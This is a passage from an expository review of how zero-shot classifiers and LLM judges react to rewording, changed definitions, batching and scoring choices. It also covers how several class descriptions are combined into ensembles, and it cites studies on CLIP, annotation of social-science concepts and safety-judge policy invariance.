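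When the prompt lists the options, models put very little probability on other wordings. When Wiegreffe and colleagues listed the options and gave instruction-tuned models two worked examples, competition among synonyms could have affected at most 5% of the answers on any of their three datasets. The stronger models put most of their probability on the listed options even without examples. Such competition is therefore probably a minor problem in current systems that list all the classes, and a larger one in systems that score each name without showing the model the alternatives.

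However, removing the competition doesn't guarantee better answers. OPT 30B and GPT-3 curie, two models trained only to predict the next token, were most accurate when the prompt didn't list the options.

### Names with several meanings

A separate text encoder has to represent an ambiguous name without access to the other class names. Examples include ImageNet's cranes and "boxer", which could be a dog or an athlete. The agency's class Company could be a business, a group of soldiers or the presence of other people. The vector for such a name probably mixes its meanings, so adding a word or two that makes the meaning clear can change the vector a lot. A prompted language model that receives the whole list has an easier task, because "boxer" appears alongside "beagle" and "pug".

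In *Waffling around for Performance*, Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested a simple way to resolve such ambiguities. They gave GPT-3 the class names in a dataset and asked what the names had in common, then added the answer to CLIP's template, as in "A photo of a breed: a boxer." Accuracy rose from 85.1% to 86.7% on photographs of pets and from 82.6% to 84.7% on food.

Adding "land use" produced the largest gain, from 40.8% to 48.9% on satellite images. The classes include forests and rivers, whose names are hardly ambiguous, so the extra words may have helped by indicating what kind of picture to expect. This makes it hard to say how much of the gain on the other datasets came from resolving ambiguity.

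A language model that writes the descriptions can also misinterpret a name. One generated description of the food "Peking duck" mentioned webbed feet. Replacing the bare name with that description would add detail about the bird instead of the dish.

### Descriptions in an unfamiliar style

The way a description is written may also affect the answer. CLIP learned mostly from full sentences about pictures, so a bare class name is unlike most of its training text. Replacing the bare name with the template "A photo of a {label}." raised its ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Hyper3-CLIP's drop to 3.3% with templates such as "food : {}." may be an extreme case of the same problem, although nobody has shown what caused it.

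Picco and colleagues suspect that style was one reason their generated descriptions often did worse than the originals. Their summariser was trained on news articles and produced text in a journalistic style. One of its descriptions of geographical locations ended with an invitation to nominate a hero on CNN's website. In another case, a model expanded the short description of the relation "film director" into two full sentences. The new text seemed more complete, but ZS-BERT's confidence in its predictions fell. Since the content changed along with the style, this is only weak evidence that style was the cause.

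*PSF-Med* (2026) separates the two better by asking a medical model that reads images about the same image in formal language ("Is there radiographic evidence of cardiomegaly?") and casual language ("Does this show a big heart?"). One internal feature of the model had values of 280 to 386 for formal questions and below 50 for casual ones. Casual wording tended to produce "yes" and formal wording "no", and the change in the feature correlated with the shift in the margin (r = 0.71). But intervening on the feature fully reversed only 23 of 158 flips, so the feature can't be the whole explanation.

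### Does the model read the description at all?

The explanations so far assume that the model uses the description's content, and Roth and colleagues give a reason to doubt this for CLIP. Adding details written by GPT-3 to the class names, such as "a round shape" for a waffle, raised average accuracy over eight datasets from 57.3% to 58.6%. Adding random words and strings of characters instead also raised it to 58.6%. This suggests that CLIP gained little from the details. It doesn't show that CLIP ignores text in general, because every prompt still contained the class name, and in the classroom study changing the descriptions raised CLIP's accuracy from 14% to 67%.

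The most direct test on language models is the November 2026 audit in which Mishra and colleagues shuffled the definitions among the category names. If "rally" came with the definition of a strike, for example, a model that followed the definitions would label a strike "rally", while one that relied on the names would still label it "strike". The researchers tested Mistral-7B on 1,000 texts per dataset, with ten rearrangements of the definitions.

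| Texts | Kept the original label | Followed the supplied definition | Gave another label | Gave no valid label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News reports of US protests | 55.8% | 10.8% | 32.4% | 1.1% |
| Reports of political violence in Pakistan | 20.9% | 12.9% | 65.3% | 0.9% |
| Sentences from party manifestos | 30.3% | 3.2% | 57.9% | 8.6% |

On all three datasets, the model kept the original label more often than it followed the definition. But the definitions still affected its answers. With the correct ones, its weighted F1 on political violence was 0.55, so it must normally have labelled far more than 21% of those reports correctly. Shuffling the definitions evidently disrupted its labelling, and most of its answers matched neither pairing. On protests, where weighted F1 was 0.66 with the correct definitions, performance fell much less, perhaps because the category names are very informative.

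Another of the experiments supports this explanation. The researchers swapped the definitions of two categories and included worked examples that still used the original labels. When neutral identifiers replaced the familiar names, Mistral-7B's weighted F1, scored against the swapped definitions, rose from 0.22 to 0.48 on protests. It rose only from 0.37 to 0.40 on political violence and hardly changed on manifestos. Familiar names seem to weaken the effect of the definitions mainly where the names are informative. For such categories, changing the name could change more predictions than rewriting the definition.

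Fine-tuning (further training on human-labelled texts from the same dataset) strengthened the original pairing. Afterwards, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B kept the original label more often on every dataset, by 4.6 to 29.4 percentage points. They followed the supplied definitions 3 to 4 points less often on protests, and the only reliable increase in following them was 2 points, for Llama on manifestos. Ordinary weighted F1 improved in all six cases, so a higher score after fine-tuning doesn't mean that a model has become better at applying written definitions.

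The main results come from open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Llama-3.3-70B showed the same preference in a smaller test with 200 texts per dataset and one rearrangement. On protests, it kept the original label in 57% of cases and followed the definition in 24.5%. The audit included no leading commercial models.

The prompts were also deliberately contradictory. A human annotator who saw the definition of a strike under the heading "rally" might assume it was a mistake and go by the name. Few users would write such a prompt. They are more likely to narrow a definition, for instance by excluding strikes from protests, and the audit didn't test whether models respond to that kind of change. In experiments with newer models and sensible competing definitions, the answers do change.

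## How can a harmless rewording be told from a change of meaning?

A classifier should give the same answers when a user rewords a class description without changing its meaning, and should change only the answers that a new rule affects. Suppose the news agency describes Company as "a business that sells goods or services". If it switches to "a firm that provides goods or services for payment", a sentence about a family bakery should still count as Company. If it switches to "a business whose shares trade on a stock exchange", the sentence should no longer count. A low flip rate is therefore not always good, because a classifier that ignored its descriptions would never change an answer.

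### Three comparisons on the same items

To separate these effects, researchers compare pairs of runs on the same items.

| What changes between the runs | What the flip rate shows |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Rerun disagreement, the random variation in the model's answers |
| The wording, but not the rule | The effect of a paraphrase, including random variation |
| The rule | The effect of a new definition, including wording and random variation |

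Suppose the agency runs all three comparisons on 1,000 unlabelled sentences. A rerun changes 10 answers, the paraphrase changes 40, and the stock-exchange definition changes 250. Wording then has a small effect, and the model clearly responds to the new rule. If the new definition had changed only 45 answers, about as many as the paraphrase did, the agency would have little evidence that the model had applied it.

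Yorke's reruns of GPT-4.1 showed that identical prompts can give different answers, especially on close calls. This can happen even at temperature 0, where a language model always picks its most probable next token. The company Thinking Machines Lab, quoted in Willison (2025), explains that providers process many users' requests together, and that the number in each group varies with demand, which slightly changes the results of the model's arithmetic. *Beyond Reproducibility*, a January 2026 study of this variation, found that models whose probabilities lie near 0 or 1 are less sensitive to it.

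### Competing definitions of the same concept

Mamaev and colleagues made all three comparisons in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*. They collected 25 definitions from published codebooks and studies: five of protest, and four each of assassination, terrorism, hate speech, climate contrarianism and fake news. They also paraphrased seven of the definitions twice, for a total of 39 prompts. For each concept, the prompts differed only in the definition.

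Three models labelled every text as "include", "exclude" or, if it lacked the information a definition required, "indeterminate". The researchers used 4,908 news texts for protest and assassination, the same assassination texts for terrorism, and 600 texts for each of the other concepts.

For two prompts a and b, the disagreement rate is the flip rate

D(a, b) = (1/n) Σ 1[ŷ_a(x) ≠ ŷ_b(x)],

where the sum runs over the n texts x labelled with both prompts, ŷ_a(x) is the label under prompt a, and 1[…] equals 1 if the labels differ and 0 if they match. The paraphrase floor is the average of D over pairs of wordings of the same definition. Definition sensitivity is the average over pairs of competing definitions. Protest has five definitions and therefore ten such pairs.

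| Concept | Gemma 4 31B, floor / sensitivity | Qwen 3.6 27B, floor / sensitivity | Claude Sonnet 5, floor / sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest | 5.6% / 39.5% | 8.7% / 44.1% | 12.0% / 47.1% |
| Assassination | 11.7% / 53.7% | 15.2% / 40.3% | 12.1% / 48.6% |
| Terrorism | 13.8% / 41.1% | 10.9% / 22.1% | 13.9% / 38.8% |
| Hate speech | 1.6% / 3.4% | 2.2% / 5.0% | 1.4% / 2.9% |
| Climate contrarianism | 7.6% / 19.9% | 11.8% / 30.4% | 11.8% / 21.0% |
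| Fake news | 9.7% / 17.2% | 4.9% / 14.3% | 22.2% / 61.0% |

Definition sensitivity was 1.8 to 7.0 times the paraphrase floor across all 18 cases. These models evidently used the definitions, whereas the smaller ones in Mishra and colleagues' audit often relied on the familiar category names. But the floors were not negligible, and on terrorism a paraphrase alone changed 11% to 14% of the labels.

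The figures for different concepts aren't directly comparable. Mamaev and colleagues deliberately included borderline protests and assassinations, which probably raised the flip rates for those concepts and for terrorism. They drew the hate speech texts at random, and no model labelled more than 3.3% of those as hate speech under any definition, so the flip rate can hardly be high. Sonnet's floor of 1.4% is only about 8 of the 600 texts, but that is a large change for a researcher who wants to study the hate speech cases, because Sonnet found only 4 to 20 of them, depending on the definition.

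Some of Sonnet's paraphrase floor is random variation, because the researchers couldn't set the model's temperature. When they reran four batches of texts with identical prompts, 5.0% of the protest labels and 12.2% of the assassination labels changed. The floor for assassination was 12.1%, so there is no sign that paraphrasing itself had any effect there, though the rerun covered only 182 labels, too few for a precise comparison. Gemma and Qwen ran at temperature 0 on the researchers' own hardware, so the researchers assume that rerunning them would change no labels. A rerun on a second platform supports this, since it changed only about 1% of the two models' labels on the four concepts tested.

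### How many people make a protest?

In one of the protest texts, about a dozen people gathered outside a high school to ask a school board member to resign. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED) counts demonstrations of three or more people, while the Mass Mobilization project requires at least 50. All three models were right to include the event under ACLED's definition and exclude it under Mass Mobilization's, and their outputs all gave the minimum of 50 as the reason for the exclusion.

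Such differences in rules greatly affect the number of protests a study would report. Gemma included 29.7% of the 3,249 protest texts under ACLED's definition and 11.4% under the Mass Mobilization one. For Sonnet, the shares were 54.4% and 12.3%. News reports often don't give crowd size, so stricter definitions can also produce more indeterminate labels. A researcher who needs a yes or no for every text must decide separately how to count the indeterminate ones.

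Small revisions are harder to distinguish from paraphrases. In 2024, the Crowd Counting Consortium, which records protests in the United States, stopped counting labour strikes and the pickets of striking workers. Replacing its 2021 definition with the 2024 one changed 9.7% of Gemma's labels, 13.0% of Qwen's and 20.3% of Sonnet's. These rates are only 1.5 to 1.7 times the paraphrase floor for protest. When only the wording of ACLED's definition changed, Sonnet's labels differed on 16.5% of the texts.

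The direction of the changes is better evidence. The new definition is stricter, so labels should move from "include" to "exclude".

| Model | From include to exclude | From exclude to include |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 264 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 284 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 309 | 14 |

A paraphrase can also push answers mostly one way, for instance by making one label word more probable, but it is unlikely to do so in all three models and always in the direction of the rule change. However, Sonnet's total share of included texts fell by only 1.7 percentage points, because about 240 more texts moved from "indeterminate" to "include" than the other way. Comparing only the totals would therefore miss most of the effect.

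When one definition is strictly narrower than another, a user can also check the labels for contradictions. Two of the study's definitions of assassination differ only in that one requires the target to die, so any text that meets the narrower definition must also meet the broader one. Of the texts that a model included under the narrower definition, it included 90.4% to 95.5% under the broader one. The model must have mislabeled the remaining 4.5% to 9.6% under at least one definition, and a user can find these texts without human labels.

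### One label for a whole batch

Sonnet's results for fake news are the highest in the study, but they are weak evidence about individual texts. The texts are single-sentence claims, while some of the definitions require facts about the outlet that published the claim. Sonnet received the 600 texts in twelve batches of 50 and tended to give every text in a batch the same label.

The classifier labelled almost every text "exclude" under one definition and "indeterminate" under two others. Under the fourth, it labelled four of the twelve batches "indeterminate" and the other eight "exclude". Of the six pairs of definitions, the labels therefore differ on nearly all the texts for two pairs, about two thirds for two, about a third for one and almost none for one. The average difference is about 61%, which is the reported definition sensitivity.

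The paraphrase floor of 22.2% comes from the same four batches. The researchers paraphrased the fourth definition twice, and Sonnet labelled every text "exclude" with both paraphrases. The floor is the average of three disagreement rates: 1/3 between the original wording and each paraphrase, and 0 between the two paraphrases. When the researchers resubmitted one of the four batches with the same prompt, all 50 labels changed to "exclude". If all four had come back that way originally, the floor would have been 0% and definition sensitivity about 67%.

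The effective sample size is therefore 12 batches rather than 600 texts. Mamaev and colleagues resampled whole batches and obtained a 95% confidence interval of 5.6% to 38.9% for the floor. Definition sensitivity is still clearly higher, but this mostly reflects which label Sonnet chose for texts that couldn't be classified.

Texts in the same prompt can influence one another in less extreme cases too. In *Judged in Company* (2026), five language models rated items for harm in batches. Grouping the items with different ones changed 23% to 32% of the ratings, while rewording the prompt changed 10% to 17%. A user who compares two descriptions should therefore keep the batches and their order fixed, or submit each item separately.

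Batching does not always lower accuracy. Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026), in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*, tested eight commercial models on 3,962 tweets labelled by experts. In batches of up to 100 tweets, six models stayed within 2 percentage points of their accuracy on single tweets. The two findings are compatible, because accuracy can stay stable even when many individual labels change.

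### Rewriting a safety policy

The comparison depends on paraphrases that keep the meaning. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) took particular care over this in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, a study of language models that act as safety judges. Such a judge takes a record of what an AI agent did and a written safety policy, and returns "safe" or "unsafe". It is in effect a zero-shot classifier with two classes and the policy as their description.

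The basic policy had six criteria, including helping with illegal activity and sharing user data without permission. Another language model rewrote it in several ways, three of which were meant to keep the meaning: changing the sentence structure, replacing words with synonyms, and moving exceptions to the front. As an example of the last, a ban on sharing private information "without verified authorization" became a statement that sharing is acceptable with authorization, followed by the ban.

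Three annotators compared each rewrite with the original on six points: the strength of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who has to justify an action, the default verdict in case of doubt, and the level of risk that counts as unsafe. A rewrite passed only if all three annotators found all six unchanged. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers had the rest rewritten until they passed too.

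Even this procedure may miss some changes of meaning. In one of the paper's examples of a synonym rewrite, "verified authorization" becomes "confirmed consent", but a court order can authorise disclosure without anyone's consent. Such changes probably don't explain much of the result, because synonym rewrites had the smallest average effect of the three kinds.

Weng and colleagues ran the original policy three times at temperature 0 to measure rerun disagreement, then subtracted it from the flip rate for each rewrite:

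excess flip rate = flip rate after the rewrite − rerun disagreement

They tested four small, cheap models and GPT-5.6-sol, the flagship of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family.

| Model | Rerun disagreement | Excess flips, all equivalent rewrites | Excess flips, exceptions moved | Verdicts changed by strict-to-lenient switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 6.4% | 32.0% |
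| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

Without the correction, GPT-5.4-mini would have looked much more sensitive to wording than it is, because most of its flips also occur when the wording stays the same. The largest effect was 9.1%, for DeepSeek when the exceptions were moved, but its confidence interval is wide (3.2% to 14.6%).

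The correction is probably slightly too large for models with high rerun disagreement. The researchers used the majority verdict of the three reruns as the reference for each case. Suppose a model gives its less common verdict on a case 10% of the time. Two single runs then disagree 18% of the time, but a single run disagrees with a majority of three only about 12% of the time. Subtracting 18% would give a negative excess even if the rewrite had no effect. The true excess for GPT-5.6-sol may therefore be slightly positive, although the corrected figure is −0.8%.

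The switch from the strict to the lenient policy kept the same risk categories but changed the threshold. Under the strict policy, the judges had to choose "unsafe" when in doubt, and under the lenient one they had to lean towards "safe" in borderline cases. All five models clearly responded to the policy. The switch changed between 32% and 71% of their verdicts, and all but one of the 516 flips went from "unsafe" to "safe".

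In Weng and colleagues' tests, the switch from strict to lenient had far larger effects than any equivalent rewrite, which contradicts their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes "with comparable strength". The conclusion is more plausible for small changes in meaning. Weakening "must not" to "should avoid" produced excess flip rates between −2.5% and 6.1%, about the same range as the equivalent rewrites. The flip rate may therefore not show whether a model has responded to a subtle policy change or just to the new wording.

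The results also depend on the policy. With a second base policy, GPT-5.4-mini went from the lowest excess flip rate of the four small models to the highest, 6.1%, while Claude Haiku had the lowest, 0.5%. Users therefore can't rely on a published figure for a model and would need to test their own policy. The study tested no remedy, but it suggests combining verdicts from several equivalent wordings as future work.

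### Flips on clear cases, and a flawed score

A flip is more worrying when the right answer is obvious. One of the benchmarks gives each case two human labels, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues called a case clear if the two labels agreed. For the four small models, 18% to 43% of all observed flips happened on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite.

Moving an exception to the front might give it more emphasis. Excluding those rewrites, the share was 15% to 34%. In one clear case, an agent had republished copyrighted health information, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek also answered "safe" in all three runs under the original policy, and again after a change of sentence structure. After the synonym rewrite and the moved exceptions, it answered "unsafe", citing the agent's failure to verify its authorisation.

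The 18% to 43% share includes some flips that would also have occurred in a plain rerun, and it is not an error rate. The excess flip rate on clear cases avoids both problems. It was 2.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3% for Claude Haiku, 3.7% for DeepSeek and 6.5% for Gemini. All four rates are statistically significant, so wording also affects cases on which people would agree.

The study combines its measures into a single Policy Invariance Score:

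score = 1 − 5 × [0.4E + 0.3(1 − R) + 0.3U]

Here E is the excess flip rate for equivalent rewrites, or zero if that rate is negative. R is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. U is the share of all flips that occur on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. Scores below zero count as zero.

GPT-5.6-sol has no excess flips and a perfect R, but it scores only 0.54 because its U is 31%. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.70 despite doing worse on both E and R. The researchers don't correct U for rerun disagreement. Since GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts changed no more often after a rewrite than on a rerun, the score may be penalising random variation instead of sensitivity to wording.

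U is also a share of flips and does not measure how many there are, so a judge can score better by flipping more often. A judge that changed one verdict in a thousand comparisons would have a U of 100% if that case was clear, and would score zero. If it also changed nine verdicts on ambiguous cases after deliberate changes to the policy, U would fall to 10% and the score would rise to about 0.85.

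The mix of cases also affects U. Half the cases behind GPT-5.4-mini's U were clear, compared with two thirds or more for the other small models, so there were fewer chances for flips to count against GPT-5.4-mini.

The weights add to the problem. Gemini's excess flip rate of 7.6% lowers its score by only 0.15 points, while DeepSeek's U of 43% lowers its score by 0.65. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that the weights reflect their own judgement, and they report every component separately, which is much more informative than the score.

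### When a reversed rule changes too little

Stable verdicts are a bad sign if the criterion has changed. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B judge whether answers to health questions met a written criterion. They then reversed the criterion and kept the answers the same, so the verdicts should have reversed too. Only 16.8% did for answers written by one model, and 32.2% for answers written by another.

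The judge also did poorly when the answer changed instead of the criterion. Its verdict reversed in only 37.7% of pairs in which one answer was designed to meet the criterion and the other to violate it. Another small model, Mistral-7B, generated the reversed criteria and the paired answers, and some may have been faulty despite a manual check. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is also small and old by current standards. Still, a paraphrase test alone might have made it look reliable.

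*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for language models that review research papers, gives a milder example of why it helps to test both kinds of change. The researchers reran the scoring prompts unchanged, paraphrased, and with all examples removed. On one measure, removing the examples raised every system's score by 0.054 to 0.170, while paraphrasing left the ranking of the systems nearly unchanged. Removing examples keeps the definition but takes away information about how to apply it, so it isn't a harmless rewording.

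### Flips that come from the scoring

Sometimes only the wording of the model's answer changes, but the program that reads it records a change in meaning. Suppose the agency's model answers "Company" with one prompt and "Business" with another. A program that accepts only exact matches would count this as a flip, although a person would treat the answers as the same.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* that such scoring accounts for much of the reported sensitivity to prompts. They tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored Gemma-2 on multiple-choice science questions by comparing the probabilities of the answer options, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. When Gemma-2 wrote out its answer and another language model checked it, the standard deviation was only about half a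 point. Careful rule-based scoring gave similarly stable results on mathematics problems, where a program recognised equivalent expressions.

This finding needs two qualifications. First, many zero-shot classifiers choose the label with the highest probability, so for their users a change in those probabilities is a real change in the output, not a scoring error. Second, the results for individual questions were less stable than the overall accuracy. When people checked a sample of the answers by hand, only 73% of the questions were either right with all 12 templates or wrong with all 12. On a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%.

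*TEXT2NGAC* (Habib, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects on the same answers. The system converts sentences about who may access which data into formal rules. The researchers paraphrased the input sentences rather than class descriptions, but the scoring problem is the same. If a paraphrase replaces "send" with "submit", the model copies the new verb, and its rule no longer exactly matches the reference rule. The researchers therefore scored the answers again, accepting those with the same meaning as the reference.

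| System and documents | Change in accuracy, exact match | Change in accuracy, same meaning accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Single model, health records | −50.0 points | −19.4 points |
| Single model, conference management | −42.1 points | −18.4 points |
| Single model, course registration | −36.1 points | −13.9 points |
| Full system, conference management | −26.3 points | −7.9 points |

More than half of each apparent loss came from the scoring. For the single model, a substantial drop remained on the first two sets of documents. For the full system, 38 sentences were too few to show whether paraphrasing did any harm, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 21 points to a gain of 5.

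Unreadable answers cause a similar problem. In the study of safety judges, Gemini 3 Flash returned badly formatted output in 153 of 735 comparisons with equivalent rewrites. Its excess flip rate was 7.6% with those cases excluded and 26.6% with each one counted as a flip. Weng and colleagues report both figures, which is better than choosing one, because a missing verdict is a failure for the user but doesn't show that the model's classification changed.

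## How are several descriptions combined, and what does it gain?

A user who can't tell which wording is best can run the classifier with several and combine the results in a description ensemble. The answer then depends less on any one wording. In most published tests, ensembling also raises accuracy or F1 by a few points, but with one common way of scoring labels, it hurts performance more often than it helps.

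The news agency would begin with a seed description of each class, such as "a business that sells goods or services" for Company. It would then generate variants of each seed, classify every sentence with each variant, and combine the results into one answer per sentence. None of these steps needs labels. The model stays the same for every variant. Picco and colleagues point out that ordinary ensembles instead combine models with different structures or training data.

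### Where the variants come from

Templates are the easiest way to vary a description. CLIP's developers used 80 of them for ImageNet, including "A photo of a big {label}" and "A photo of a small {label}". These differ in meaning, and together they cover more kinds of photograph than either does alone. A template changes only the words around the class name, so it rarely introduces an error, but it adds little information about the class.

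Paraphrasing can replace every word of a description but should keep its meaning. Summarising or extending a description removes or adds content, so it can change which items belong to the class. For their Gen-Z classifier, Kumar and colleagues had ChatGPT write 20 paraphrases of each description and checked all of them by hand.

Picco and colleagues used paraphrasing, summarising and two kinds of extension, and their length settings may explain some of the odd texts. For extension, GPT-2 and the model trained on the openings of Wikipedia articles had to write between 80 and 120 tokens. The summariser had to write at least 80 tokens. If the same setting applied to relations, its "summary" of the description of "film director", which has only about ten words, had to be several times as long as the original. The paraphraser could write at most 60 tokens, which is too short for some of the original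 definitions. One of its texts for works of art deals only with quotations and headlines and no longer mentions books or songs. Extension also added errors, such as a text for Facility that gives "California" as another name for Mexico City.

A language model can also write descriptions from scratch. Baltzi, Spanos and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Templates*, tested this with 17 CLIP-style models on 12 sets of satellite and aerial photographs. GPT-5 wrote questions suited to each dataset, and five smaller open models wrote the descriptions by answering every question four times for each class. Llama 3.1 was the most consistent of the five. The table gives accuracy averaged over all 17 CLIP-style models and 12 datasets. Centring means subtracting the average image vector from each image's vector, which requires a set of images but no labels.

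| Descriptions | Accuracy | Accuracy with centring |
|---|---|---|
| One template, "a satellite image of a {class}" | 63.7% | 65.5% |
| Several templates for overhead images | 64.5% | 65.9% |
| Several descriptions by Llama 3.1 | 64.7% | 67.4% |

Using more detailed descriptions does not always improve the ensemble. Without centring, the richer descriptions were hardly better than the templates, and the generated texts lowered accuracy for most pairs of model and dataset. With centring, Llama's descriptions were 1.5 points ahead of the templates.

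### Averages and votes

With separate encoders, a user can average the vectors of a class's descriptions before any input arrives. For N descriptions d_1, …, d_N of class c, the averaged vector is

ḡ_c = (1/N) Σ g(d_i),

and it takes the place of the vector of a single description. The user stores it, so once the text encoder has processed the descriptions, an ensemble of 80 costs no more per image than a single template.

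Another option is to score the item with each description and average the scores. If the score is a dot product, this gives the same result, because

f(x) · ḡ_c = (1/N) Σ f(x) · g(d_i).

The two methods can give different results with cosine similarity, which Baltzi and colleagues use. The average of several vectors of length 1 is shorter than 1 unless they all point the same way, and cosine similarity divides by that length. A class whose descriptions differ widely therefore gets a larger boost.

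Suppose the agency has ten descriptions per class, and a sentence has an average cosine similarity of 0.30 with the Company descriptions and 0.27 with the Fruit descriptions. The average similarity between pairs of descriptions is 0.9 for Company and 0.7 for Fruit, so the averaged vectors have lengths of 0.954 and 0.854. Dividing the sentence's average similarities by these lengths gives its similarity to each averaged vector, which is 0.314 for Company and 0.316 for Fruit. Averaging the vectors therefore selects Fruit, while averaging the scores selects Company.

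Voting uses only the predicted classes, so it works even when a language model returns a written answer without scores, but it doesn't account for how close each decision was. The next table shows three runs on the same sentence, each with different descriptions of both classes.

| Run | Company score | Fruit score | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.31 | Company |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.29 | Company |
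| 3 | 0.24 | 0.28 | Fruit |
| Average | 0.287 | 0.293 | Fruit |

Company wins the vote two to one, but Fruit has the higher average because it won its one run by a wider margin. Neither answer is right in principle. Voting limits the influence of the third Company description, which helps if that description is poor but hurts if it mentions something important that the others leave out.

The vote also depends on how the user pairs the descriptions. If the agency swaps the Fruit descriptions in runs 1 and 2, Company wins the first run by 0.32 to 0.29 but loses the second by 0.30 to 0.31, and Fruit wins the vote, although the averages stay the same. With ten descriptions for each of 16 classes, there are 10¹⁶ combinations, so any vote covers only a tiny share of them.

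Baltzi and colleagues avoid pairing. They rank the descriptions of all classes together by similarity to the image and take a majority vote among the top k. In the example, two of the top three descriptions belong to Company, but three of the top five belong to Fruit. They found at most modest gains from this kind of voting and still used averaging by default.

The difference can be larger when a language model gives ratings. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) had five language models judge dialogues, answers and summaries, each with an original prompt and four paraphrases. The average of the five ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.54 to 0.55, compared with 0.44 to 0.47 for majority voting. Requiring more than half of the prompts to agree gave 0.55 to 0.63, but this rule gives no rating when there is no majority, so the higher correlations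 may come from an easier set of items.

Most of those ratings were on scales from 1 to 5 or 1 to 10, so the answers could be meaningfully averaged. With unordered classes such as Company and Fruit, the user has to average the scores for each class instead, and the advantage over voting may be smaller.

### Averaged templates in image models

Averaging the 80 templates raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 3.5 points over the single template "A photo of a {label}." The total gain over the bare class name was almost 5 points. Across 36 datasets, choosing suitable templates and averaging them also raised average accuracy by almost 5 points over bare names. CLIP's developers compare this to the gain from using four times as much compute.

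Using several templates instead of one gained less in Baltzi and colleagues' tests, about 0.8 points. Their single template already mentioned satellite images, so it was probably a stronger starting point than a generic sentence. The other templates also differed from it in content, so even this small gain may not come entirely from averaging.

Researchers still average the vectors of several templates. In *PhenoLIP*, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to recognise phenotypes, the observable signs of a disease, in medical images. For each of 1,187 phenotypes, they average the vectors of eight templates, such as "Diagnosis of [CLASS_NAME]" and "Findings consistent with [CLASS_NAME]", to reduce sensitivity to phrasing. The model's accuracy on this task was 10.8%, the best of the seven models they compared and far above the 0.08% expected from guessing. But their experiments vary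 the encoders, the training method and the data, not the number of templates, so they don't show whether averaging helped.

### UDEBO's vote over text spans

Picco and colleagues call their ensemble UDEBO, for "unsupervised description boosting". It uses 40 descriptions of each class, ten from each of the four generators. The classifiers are SMXM for named entities and ZS-BERT for relations.

Named entities complicate the vote, because two runs can disagree about where an entity begins and ends as well as about its class. UDEBO therefore counts votes for a span, which is a word or a sequence of neighbouring words. For a span s and a class e,

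v(s, e) = the number of runs that assign class e to s or to any part of s.

Picco and colleagues illustrate this with the phrase "London Bridge" and ten runs.

| Number of runs | Words labelled | Class |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | London Bridge | Facility |
| 4 | London | Location |
| 2 | Bridge | Facility |

For the whole span "London Bridge", Facility gets 4 + 2 = 6 votes and Location gets 4. UDEBO labels the span Facility and drops the shorter spans "London" and "Bridge". If only exact matches counted, the two votes for "Bridge" would be lost, and Facility and Location would tie, each with four votes for its most-voted span.

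Under this rule, a long span collects all the votes for the shorter spans inside it, so its total can never be lower than theirs. This gives the right result for "London Bridge", but if one run labelled too many words, its span could also collect the votes of runs that had found the correct boundaries.

The ensemble improved macro-F1 on all four datasets. The table also gives the best single-generator result, with one description per class chosen by an entropy score (a measure of the model's uncertainty).

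| Dataset | Test classes | Original descriptions | Best single generator | UDEBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes, general entities | 3 | 29.12% | 32.78% | 36.15% |
| MedMentions, biomedical entities | 5 | 21.70% | 19.41% | 22.97% |
| FewRel, relations | 16 | 17.89% | 19.90% | 22.12% |
| WikiZS, relations | 15 | 30.97% | 24.56% | 34.25% |

The gain on FewRel is 4.2 points, although the paper's text gives it as 6. On MedMentions and WikiZS, all four generators did worse than the original descriptions when they supplied one description per class, but the ensemble did better. This suggests combining can help even when the generated texts are poor. The evidence is not conclusive, because the entropy score may have picked descriptions that were worse than a generator's average.

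On the two entity datasets, the gain in F1 came entirely from precision. On OntoNotes, precision rose from 21.0% to 31.1% while recall fell from 48.2% to 46.5%. On MedMentions, precision rose from 16.8% to 19.5%, but recall fell by about a fifth, from 40.6% to 32.7%. A user who wants to find every mention of a medical concept might therefore prefer the original descriptions, despite their lower F1. On the relation datasets, both precision and recall rose.

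All these scores are low. Even with the ensemble, an average of more than two thirds of the labels that SMXM assigned per class on OntoNotes were wrong. On FewRel, which has 16 equally common test classes, accuracy rose from 21.6% to 25.7%, compared with about 6% for random guessing. Three and five entity classes are a small basis for general conclusions, since one class with unusually good or bad descriptions can move the average by several points. The paper reports one result per method and dataset, so it is unclear how much a new set of generated descriptions would change that result.

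How much computation the extra descriptions add depends on the classifier. ZS-BERT can store its description vectors, but with 40 descriptions for each of three classes, SMXM needs 120 passes per sentence instead of 3. Picco and colleagues list the added computation as a limitation for large datasets.

They also tested three large language models that are now long out of date. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, the best of the three on biomedical entities, had an F1 score of 0.25 on MedMentions but only 0.10 on OntoNotes. Their example prompt listed class names, such as "BUILDING_NAME", without descriptions, so the comparison doesn't show how the ensemble would fare against a language model given full definitions.

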